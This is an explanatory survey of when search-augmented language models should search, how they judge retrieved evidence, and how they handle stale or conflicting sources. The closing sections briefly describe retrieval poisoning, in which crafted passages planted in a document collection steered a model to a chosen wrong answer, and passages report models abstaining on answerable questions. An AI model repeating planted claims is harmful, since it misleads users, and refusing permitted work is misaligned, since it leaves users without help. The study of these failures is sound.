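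The retrieval version had no reranker. The model picked out the medical terms, software fetched the five official names with the closest embeddings, and the model chose one of the five. With retrieval, GPT-5.2 produced no invented codes, and the two Claude models produced one each. The share of outdated codes fell from 4–5% to under 1%.

Choosing the right code is harder than choosing a real one. The models' F1 scores were 44–61% when they found and coded the terms from memory, but 19–23% with retrieval. A second measure, the overlap between the coded stretches of text and the reference, rose from 5–9% to 12–15%, so it's unclear from the study whether retrieval made the coding more accurate overall. Both measures also depend on reference codes that came partly from commercial software made by the researchers' company, which competes with the models they tested. The count of invented codes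 doesn't depend on those reference codes, since anyone can check whether a code exists.

One plausible cause of the wrong choices is that the pipeline searched with the extracted term alone. Clinicians often write abbreviations such as "MCV", and the five official names closest to an abbreviation may not include the right one. When it is missing, a model that has to choose from the list will pick a real code that is wrong.

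### The search agent's loop

A search agent could search again with the abbreviation spelled out. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the search loop as an algorithm.

1. The model reasons about the question and writes a query between two markers.
2. The software detects the closing marker, pauses the model and sends the query to a search engine.
3. The software pastes the results into the text, and the model continues writing from there.
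4. The model writes another query or a final answer. A final answer ends the loop, as does reaching a fixed number of actions.

If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence that tells it to rethink.

For the passport question, a first query about renewal times might return pages from several countries. After reading the scanned passport, the agent can name the issuing country in a second query. If those results mention a strike, it can then search for the strike's dates. Deciding when to stop is harder, because the agent has to judge whether it has sufficient context, meaning text that contains enough information for a definite answer.

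Newer agents have more tools. The agent in *Harness-1* (2026) can send up to five different queries at once, search for an exact string, open a full document and check a claim against the documents it has kept. It has at most 40 turns. Its instructions are to wrap up when the text it holds passes 75% of the available space, and to end the search at 90%.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from commercial products, donated by 613 users. When the products searched, Claude sent an average of 1.8 queries per user message, DeepSeek 2.6, ChatGPT 3.1 and Grok 4.6. Most user messages had more than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. Later queries added exact dates, places and names. The products also used different search engines. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from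 Claude's, so the same question can turn up quite different evidence depending on the product.

### Files, calendars and code

The travel date in the passport question is in the user's mailbox, which no public search engine covers. The model searches private sources using the same loop with different tools. It can look up a range of dates with a calendar tool. In a code repository, it may search for the exact name of a function, open the files that use that function and run the program to see what happens.

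An agent can reach these sources only if someone grants it access. Access is usually granted for a particular service and type of action, so an assistant may be able to read a calendar but not add events to it. In a company, the search software also has to check whether the user is allowed to see a passage before returning it, because anything in the model's prompt can end up in the answer. For example, the company's index may include a salary file that the employee asking the question isn't allowed to see.

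Permission to read a source doesn't imply permission to send its contents elsewhere. Amani and colleagues found that about 80% of the terms in an agent's first web query came from the conversation history. An agent that has just read a mailbox could put a name or a booking number into a public search. The passport assistant's web query needs only the issuing country and the type of service, so it should leave out everything else.

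Inspecting a file before loading it can also be optional. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) built a task in which an agent must load a table from a file without being told how the file separates its columns. The agent can guess from the file's name and run its code, or first take an extra step to run a small test that reveals the format. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much is lost if the run fails.

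### When a search is worth its cost

A search is worth making if the expected gain in correctness, times the value of a correct answer, exceeds the cost of the search. If $p_S$ is the chance of a correct answer with search, $p_M$ the chance from memory, $v$ the value of a correct answer and $c$ the extra cost, the rule is

$$v\,(p_S - p_M) > c.$$

*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) traces this kind of reasoning to information value theory, which Howard formalised in 1966.

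In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) provide measurements for the rule. They ran a DeepSeek model repeatedly on 400 questions that each require combining facts from Wikipedia, with and without permission to search. Search raised the share of correct answers from 69.4% to 73.6% and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. At one dollar per million tokens, the extra 5,760 tokens cost about 0.58 cents. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the gain in accuracy is worth $0.0418 \times 20 \approx 0.84$ cents, which is more than the search costs.

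The first two rows of the table below use these measurements. The other rows use invented chances and values, with the same cost of 0.58 cents.

| Question | Correct from memory | Correct with search | Value of a correct answer | Expected benefit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average test question | 69.4% | 73.6% | 20 cents | 0.84 cents | Search |
| The same question, worth less | 69.4% | 73.6% | 10 cents | 0.42 cents | Answer |
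| Capital of Mongolia | 99.9% | 99.9% | 20 cents | 0 | Answer |
| Current passport waiting time | 40% | 90% | 50 dollars | 25 dollars | Search |
| Whether the user would pay for the fast service | 50% | 50% | 50 dollars | 0 | Ask the user |

Low confidence alone is a poor reason to search, as in the last row, where no web page contains the answer. The rule has to estimate how much a search would help, which is different from how unsure the model is.

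The gain from searching is hard to predict for a given question. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, Ning and colleagues found that search raised the chance of a correct answer by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points between questions. They tried to predict the gain from the model's own forecasts, the wording of the question and the results on earlier questions. None of the predictors explained more than 2% of the variation, and training on 1,100 questions barely helped. The predictors learned to identify difficult questions, but searching may not make those questions easier.

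Estimating the gain from a search also uses tokens. Ning and colleagues tested a simple check in which the model answers twice from memory and searches only if the answers differ. The answers agreed 65% of the time. Skipping those searches saved an average of 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210, and accuracy was 1.87 points lower than when the model always searched. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the check was about a quarter of a cent per question worse than always searching.

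The questions come from collections published in 2018 and 2021, and the model could answer most of them from memory. For questions about last week's prices, searching would help much more, and the gain would be easier to predict.

Ding and colleagues give a correct answer 1 point if it comes from memory but only $\gamma$ points if the model retrieved first, where $\gamma$ is below 1. If the model's chance of answering correctly is $p_M$ from memory and $p_S$ after retrieval, it should retrieve when $\gamma\,p_S \ge p_M$. On questions about obscure people and things, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 22.6% correctly from memory and 57.8% when it always retrieved. For an average question, retrieval therefore gives a higher expected score when $\gamma$ is above $0.226/0.578 \approx 0.39$. With its reasoning mode off, the model retrieved for 97.7% of questions, and its decisions hardly depended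 on $\gamma$. With reasoning on, it retrieved for 61.4%, but its decisions still depended only weakly on $\gamma$.

Overconfidence caused much of the trouble. On average, the model's stated confidence was about 62 points away from its actual accuracy. A statistical correction fitted on other questions cut the gap to about 3 points. Putting the corrected figure in the prompt made the model respond more to the cost, although the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

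### From fixed rules to trained agents

Early retrieval systems searched once for every question. This is simple and never skips a needed search, but it wastes searches on facts the model can recall and may add irrelevant passages to the prompt.

Researchers then looked for ways to decide when to search. FLARE (Jiang et al., 2023) has the model draft its next sentence. If any token in the draft has a low probability, the software uses the draft to form a query, retrieves passages and has the model rewrite the sentence. Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023) trains the model to write special tokens that trigger retrieval and others that grade the retrieved passages and its own text. Adaptive-RAG (Jeong et al., 2024) uses a small trained classifier to sort questions by complexity. It answers simple questions without retrieval, searches once for moderate ones and searches several times for complex ones.

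Each trigger can miss cases that need a search. FLARE relies on token probabilities, which are a poor sign of when to search for some reasoning models and for outdated facts. Adaptive-RAG's classifier can easily label "How long does a passport renewal take?" as simple, although the answer changes from month to month.

In 2025, researchers began to train the whole process of searching and answering by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Search-R1* rewards only a final answer that exactly matches the reference, and gives the model no examples of when to search or what a good query looks like. *ReSearch*, from the same month, takes a similar approach. *Search-R1* also excludes the retrieved text from the training signal, because the model did not write it. Including that text lowered the larger *Search-R1*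 model's average accuracy from 43.1% to 34.3%.

They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on seven sets of questions with a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9% | 27.6% |
| One retrieval, no extra training | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 (better version of each model) | 32.5% | 43.1% |

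Training explains some of the advantage over a single retrieval, since the single-retrieval models were not trained on this kind of question. But the 7B model trained without search reached only 27.6%, so searching also contributed. Searching helped most on questions that need several facts. On Bamboogle, one such set, accuracy rose from 20.8% with a single retrieval to 43.2%.

The reward in *Search-R1* does not penalize searching, so a model that answers correctly after five searches gets the same reward as one that answers correctly from memory. Jin and colleagues found that the number of searches rose during training. In a later comparison on a set of real Google queries, *Search-G1* (2026) reports 3.1 searches per question for Search-R1 and 2.2 for an untrained model with the same search tool. These results suggest that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, is wrong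 to list avoiding unnecessary searches among the things this training teaches.

Several later methods try to teach models to avoid unnecessary searches. Search-G1 bases part of its reward on the model's internal activations, which it uses to estimate whether the model needs retrieval and whether it relies on the evidence. In a comparison with Search-R1, it scored 51.2% with 1.9 searches per question, against 41.7% for Search-R1. *Search-G1* also describes three other approaches. SAAS compares attempts with search switched on and off, which comes closest to measuring the gain from searching. β-GRPO rewards a correct answer only if the model was confident in the wording of its queries, and KbPO rewards behaviour that fits both the model's certainty from memory and the quality of the retrieved text. *R²-Searcher* (2026) trains models to balance retrieval and reasoning step by step.

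Penalizing each step in the reward may not be enough to teach a model when to check. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the file task with a reward that shrank with every test and every run of the code. The model learned to test first every time, even when running the code straight away would have reduced the reward less. When they also gave it estimates of the likely format, it began to vary its choice with the size of the penalties, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

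### Searching for answers that do not exist

A reward for correct answers also doesn't train a model to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested how search affects models' responses to questions that have no definite answer. Their test set has 1,188 questions, although the three categories they list add up to 1,158. About half are unanswerable, and the rest are similar questions that can be answered.

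- **Unknown answers.** "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- **False premises.** "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Underspecified questions.** "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state.

The main comparison covers GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Hermes3-3B. Each model answered with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia, as of August 2025, up to ten times per question. A language model graded the replies, counting requests for clarification as abstentions. Its grades matched a human annotator's on 84 of 100 unanswerable questions.

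To measure cost, Xie and colleagues define Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

$$\text{TPC}=\frac{\sum_q \left(g_q+\lambda x_q+\mu |S_q|\right)}{\sum_q \text{Correct}(q)}.$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $|S_q|$ the number of searches. $\text{Correct}(q)$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Reading a token counts as a quarter of writing one ($\lambda=0.25$), and a search counts as 500 written tokens ($\mu=500$). If a model writes 400 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once, the total is $400+500+500=1{,}400$. If it does this for every question and gets 60% right, its TPC is $1{,}400/0.6\approx 2{,}333$.

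The paper's weight for a search looks mistakenly low. The paper derives it from prices of 5 dollars per 1,000 searches and 60 cents per million written tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, so the TPC figures greatly understate the cost of searching.

| Average of nine models | Correct answers, without → with search | Correct abstentions, without → with search | TPC, without → with search |
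|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answers | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% | 400 → 813 |
| False premises | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% | 301 → 730 |
| Underspecified questions | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% | 441 → 757 |
| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% | 382 → 765 |

The paper reports an overall 24.0% gain in answer accuracy and a 12.8% loss in abstention accuracy. These are relative changes. In percentage points, answer accuracy rose by 13.3 and abstention accuracy fell by 7.0.

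One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the fall in correct abstention. It abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and on 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. (The published overall figure of 54.7% without search is about a point higher than the average of the nine models' scores.) The harm is more consistent on underspecified questions. Even excluding Hermes3-3B, correct abstention on these fell from about 27%, which was already poor, to about 23%.

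The search results help to explain this. A search for the capital of Georgia returns pages about Tbilisi, which look like good evidence, and few pages would mention that the question is ambiguous. Xie and colleagues found that only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Six of the models abstained correctly 89–99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but only 16–20% of the time when none did.

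Additional searches helped little after the first few. One search raised o4-mini's overall accuracy from 57.4% to 59.9%, and a limit of three raised it to 60.9%. Allowing up to 19 gave no further gain, while correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% and TPC rose from 722 to about 9,100. For questions that ended correctly, the researchers also shortened each series of searches to find the earliest point at which the model could have stopped. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question where 0.36 would have been enough, about 70% more than needed.

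A prompt telling six of the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered answer accuracy from 71.4% to 69.9%. Prompts with worked examples of abstention raised correct abstention further, to 63.4%, with answer accuracy at 69.6%. Adding documents to the collection that explained why questions were unanswerable raised correct abstention only to 53.8%, possibly because the search engine ranked them too low to reach the models.

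### When commercial products search

Some products have the opposite problem and search too little. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models, each with its maker's own search tool, on 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about known facts. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. It was right in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched, but in 90 of the 152 where it didn't, it chose "not enough information" when a search could have found the answer.

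Part of the good behaviour depended on how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a time word such as "2025", "recent" or "latest", compared with almost none of the general questions.

| Share of news questions searched | With a time word | Without a time word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

A user who asks "How long does a passport renewal take?" gives no such hint. Adding "currently" might be enough to trigger a search.

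The audit has serious flaws, most of which the researchers report. Their software recorded a search for every Gemini 2.5 Flash reply, even when none took place, and its record for Claude 3.5 Haiku is unreliable. All five models were meant to receive an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received it. Some questions refer to an unnamed article, and some answers marked as correct are wrong. The models are small and old, and each answered every question only once. These problems can't account for the whole gap between 90% and 20%, but the gap may not hold for other products or settings.

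Newer models differ just as much. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models released between February and May 2026. They then switched search off and reran each model on the prompts that had led it to search. Language models rated how factual the replies were on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Factuality with search | Factuality with search off |
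|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search improved the ratings of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched most often but did not improve in factuality, and it may have searched for many things it could have answered from memory. The ratings are rough, since they came within one point of human ratings only 67–77% of the time.

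The instructions a company gives its model explain some of the differences in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 instead of 140 when given o4-mini's instructions. Even with the same instructions, o4-mini searched more than three times as often, so a developer who wants fewer searches may have to change the model as well as the instructions.

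## Judging and using the evidence that comes back

A search gives the assistant a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets, and the assistant can open a page to get its text. For the passport question, the list might include the passport office's own page, a travel agent's guide from two years ago and a forum post about another country. The assistant has to judge whether this material is enough to answer the question and which parts to believe.

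### Relevant, sufficient and true

A search engine ranks pages by relevance, or how closely they match the topic of the query. A history of the passport office is relevant to a question about waiting times but doesn't answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter test, in which a retrieved text is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. The text must contain everything needed for a definite answer, so it fails if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

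A model may combine facts from the text, but it may not invent links between them. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. An ambiguous question can also have sufficient context, as long as the text distinguishes the possible meanings and gives an answer for each. A page that lists waiting times for both the ordinary and the fast service would be sufficient, although the assistant still doesn't know which service the user would pay for.

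Entailment is a different test, which starts from a particular answer and asks whether the text supports it. Sufficiency needs no answer in advance, so software can check it before the model has written anything. Neither test establishes truth. Suppose the waiting time has risen from three weeks to six, and the assistant finds an old page that gives three:

| Test | What it asks | Result for the old page |
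|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the text about this topic? | Pass |
| Sufficiency | Does it contain enough for a definite, plausible answer? | Pass |
| Entailment | Does it support this particular answer? | Pass for "three weeks", fail for "six weeks" |
| Truth | Is the answer correct? | Fail |

Relevance scores are a poor way to check whether retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested whether they could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones on the same topic. On SQuAD, a standard question set, the AUROC was 0.69 for embedding similarity and 0.63 for a reranker, while a model trained to detect missing answers reached 0.86. On MS MARCO, another question set, the reranker did best at 0.83 and the missing-answer detector fell to 0.70. Developers therefore have to tune any such filter on the kind of question the system will receive. The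 paper also tested an entailment model as a filter for updates that silently change one fact in a stored passage. The model accepted near-copies containing the changed fact, and its AUROC was 0.18, far worse than guessing.

Retrieved passages are most likely to be relevant but insufficient when a question needs several facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, retrieved passages from 609 news articles for questions that each needed two to four facts. The ten best passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

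### Deciding when to answer

To test whether a model can judge if a text is sufficient to answer a question, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93.0% of the labels, and 87.0% without the example. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, matched 87.8%. An entailment model that also received the correct answer matched 82.6%, mainly because it rejected more than a quarter of the sufficient texts. With so few cases, the best rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

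The researchers then used the rater to sort questions from three collections and compared how models answered them. The main comparison covered Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B, all from 2024. Even with sufficient context, the models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. With insufficient context, the leading models were still right 35–62% of the time.

Much of that success probably came from parametric knowledge, since the models could answer many of the questions without any text. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could easily be right. In other cases, the text contained only part of the necessary information, and the model had to fill in the rest. One question was about who originally voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text included a description of the game and the fact that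 Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues' alternative, selective generation, combines the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence to estimate the chance of a wrong answer. They fit a logistic regression, which has the form

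$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}},$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence from 0 to 1, and $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not. The weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ come from questions with known answers. The system abstains when the estimated chance of error exceeds a limit that the developer sets. With the invented weights $b_0=2$, $b_1=-3$ and $b_2=-1$, the estimates are:

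| Confidence | Context | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Sufficient | 15% |
| 60% | Sufficient | 31% |
| 90% | Insufficient | 33% |
| 60% | Insufficient | 55% |

With a limit of 50%, the system abstains only in the bottom row. A medical service might set the limit at 20% and answer only in the top row.

Compared with using confidence alone, the method increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about. On Musique, a harder set of questions, Gemma gained nothing, and the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero. The method also depends on the confidence score, which is often poor.

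Retrieved text also made the models less likely to abstain, and later work on over-searching found the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the text contained answers the models lacked.

Newer models sometimes answer without enough evidence and sometimes abstain when they have enough. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models filled gaps in the evidence with plausible but unsupported statements. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best at abstaining when it should, but it also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant, reports that Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-20b all did worse with five retrieved abstracts than with none. When the abstracts lacked the answer, the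 Qwen models tended to decline even if they could have tried to answer from memory. Added text had the opposite effect on the 2024 models, so a developer can't assume that it will make a model more likely to answer.

### Retrieved but not read

Sufficient text doesn't help if the model never opens it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model tested. The facts cover 62 changes to drug labels, 52 financial facts, 47 athlete transfers, 43 deaths, 13 changes of senior company officers and 8 reclassifications of chemicals. Because each fact has an old and a current value, the researchers could distinguish outdated answers from other mistakes.

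Seven configurations of six models received the same ten search results for each fact, except for two facts that lacked a usable set of results. The results always included the page with the current value, and the models could open pages or search within them. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest GPT-5.6 model, with OpenAI's own web search. They counted a citation as unfaithful if the cited page contradicted the value in the answer.

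| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Episodes with no page opened | Answers with an unfaithful citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own web search | 93.5% | 53.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4% | 13.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0% | 64.6% | 4.9% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6% | 56.5% | 6.4% |
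| qwen3-8b | 85.8% | 76.0% | 9.4% |

The accuracy figures exclude abstentions. Search raised every model's accuracy at judging claims true or false by 27–42 percentage points. How much a model read depended on the search tool as well as the model. Luna skipped the pages in 9.9% of episodes with the shared results but in 53.6% with its own search.

Across the seven configurations with shared results, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were stale, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For sports transfers, the open models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. The snippets gave the player's current club for 34 of the 47 transfers and the old club for 33, so for at least 20 players they gave both. For those players, a model that read only the snippets had to choose between two clubs, often with little to show which was newer.

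The gap between 6.4% and 1.3% doesn't prove that opening a page prevents stale answers, because the comparison pools different models, and qwen3-8b, the smallest and least accurate, also opened pages least often. Snippets are also often enough, since they contained the current value for about 90% of the deaths and financial facts, but for only 8% of the changes to drug labels.

Luna made such an error with its own web search on 8 August 2026, when the researchers asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, received 18 results and opened none. It confirmed that he was and cited an outdated article from the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The search query included Chriss's name and the word "CEO", which would favour old pages about him. Limiting the search to the official website did not prevent the error, because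 companies leave old announcements online.

Models were given open questions and asked to cite a source. When their answers were outdated, 27 of the 33 citations that addressed the point led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 when their answers were current. A reader who opens the page cited for an outdated answer would therefore often find the correct fact there.

Walters and colleagues then placed the page directly in the prompt. They tested three models on 50 claims, each naming an athlete's former club, and counted how often the models accepted them.

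| Old club accepted as current | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

The model gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search results, so not reading explains its errors well. But qwen3-8b still made errors when it had the page, so not reading doesn't explain all of its errors. Two of the models accepted more old claims with search results than with no evidence, possibly because without evidence they were more likely to reply that they couldn't verify the claim.

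A long page can also push the question far back in the prompt. The researchers re-ran 157 checks that models had failed, this time repeating the question after each opened page, and the models got 41 right. Because they re-ran only failures, some of the 41 may be due to chance.

### What the layers show

Walters and colleagues examined three models' internal activations to study the errors that remain when the page is in the prompt. A model computes its next token through a series of layers. The researchers used two methods, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, to convert the activations at each layer into scores for possible tokens. They gave the models a short list of facts about a player, including the old club, and asked for the current club. A second version of the prompt added the player's current Wikipedia page.

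For the footballer Anthony Gordon, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 in one of qwen3-8b's last layers and lowered Newcastle United's by 5.96, and the model correctly answered Barcelona. When qwen3-8b failed to update its answer, the page raised the new club's score by less and lowered the old club's by only 2.41 on average, compared with 7.39 when it did update. In the failed cases for both qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b, the new club typically ranked above the old one at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few.

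These readings suggest that the page affected the models even when they gave the old answer. They don't show why the models gave the old club, because the researchers observed the activations without changing them. The old club was also in the prompt's list of facts, so the models may have taken it from there rather than from memory. The analysis covers only club names and includes only 9 failures for gemma-4-31b and 13 for qwen3-8b.

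### When memory and evidence disagree

Models can also make the reverse error and drop a correct fact because a document contradicts it. How often this happens depends on how convincing the document is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses this to explain why two earlier studies got different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and models kept the answer from memory 47% of the time. Jian Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* also describes a more recent test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% on questions that relied on what it had learned in training to 33.7% when highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

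Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, examined whether models tell the user about such a conflict. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics. Without a document, every model answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time. The researchers then added a document that argued for a wrong answer.

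In a multiple-choice test that also included two older collections of questions, the models usually chose the document's answer. They rejected it most often in the older collection with the most obviously false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more than the other models did. Only about a third of all replies mentioned a conflict, and GPT-5.4 mentioned one most often. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the reply, so a user who saw only the reply could miss the warning.

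Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 tended to do them and correct the claim. As the false claim became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged it fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models themselves rated plausibility, so experts might rank the documents differently. Still, the errors the models didn't mention were the ones a user would be least likely to notice.

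Instructing a model always to trust the retrieved text would prevent some stale answers but make it easier to mislead with a false document. A better rule takes the kind of fact into account. Let $m$ be the chance that memory is right about this kind of fact and $e$ the chance that the page is right. If they give different answers, their errors are independent and exactly one of them is right, then

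$$P(\text{page right})=\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+m(1-e)}.$$

For a waiting time that changes every few months, $m$ might be 0.3, and a page with $e=0.9$ has a 95% chance of being right. For an established medical fact, $m$ might be 0.98, and a page with the same $e$ has only a 16% chance of being right. These inputs are invented, and a model can't reliably look up its own $m$, but it can usually tell whether a fact is likely to change.

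### When sources disagree with each other

Siyi Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 25% of the texts retrieved from the web for a question contain conflicting information, as cited in Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). Under Joren and colleagues' definition, such text is insufficient unless it also shows which claim applies, for example by giving the date of each.

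What a model learned in training still influences which source it relies on. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested six models on pairs of conflicting texts in different languages. Accuracy was highest when what the models had learned was correct in both languages, and lowest when it was wrong in both. A wrong answer learned in the language of the question could also lead a model to reject correct evidence in the other language. An assistant answering a question in English could therefore reject an accurate notice in Mongolian because the notice conflicts with an outdated figure from its English training text.

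Often only one retrieved passage addresses the question, and it is wrong. In August 2026, Setiawan tested this case on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He replaced the right answer in each passage with a similar but wrong one. For instance, he changed the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. He then put each altered passage in the prompt with four others that didn't contain the answer. The models should have abstained, so Setiawan counted any answer as a failure.

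When all five passages lacked the answer and the prompt allowed abstention, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. With a misleading passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan compared five ways of prompting or checking the models:

| Method | Answered despite a misleading passage | Answered with good passages | Known correct answers lost |
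|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| Reasoning about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstaining if the answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstaining if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions that a model answered correctly with good passages and permission to abstain. The two checks against memory applied only when the model was confident in what it remembered. They stopped most of the misleading passages, but also eliminated a third to a half of these correct answers.

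Asking the models to reason about whether the text was sufficient helped little because the misleading text did contain enough information to answer the question. The planted name was also hard to detect because the models could answer only 12% of these questions from memory and nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. Larger models know more and may do better, but they would have the same problem with facts newer than their training data. The models in this test had no second source to check against, but a search agent can find one.

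### Stale, false and planted pages

Some web pages are outdated, some were never accurate and some were published to mislead. Outdated pages affect ordinary questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country.

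Planted pages can mislead a model because relevance ranking doesn't check whether a page is true. In an experiment Setiawan cites, Zou and colleagues (2025) added five crafted passages per question to a collection of documents and got the wrong answer they wanted more than 90% of the time. On the open web, a planted page also has to rank high enough to appear in the assistant's search results. A model that relies on snippets can then repeat a false claim without opening the page.

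Chatbots repeated false claims more often after they gained web access. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of its tests in August 2024 and 35% a year later, The Decoder reported. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked the rise in false claims to web access and fewer refusals, and noted that these changes had also made the chatbots more useful on some questions.

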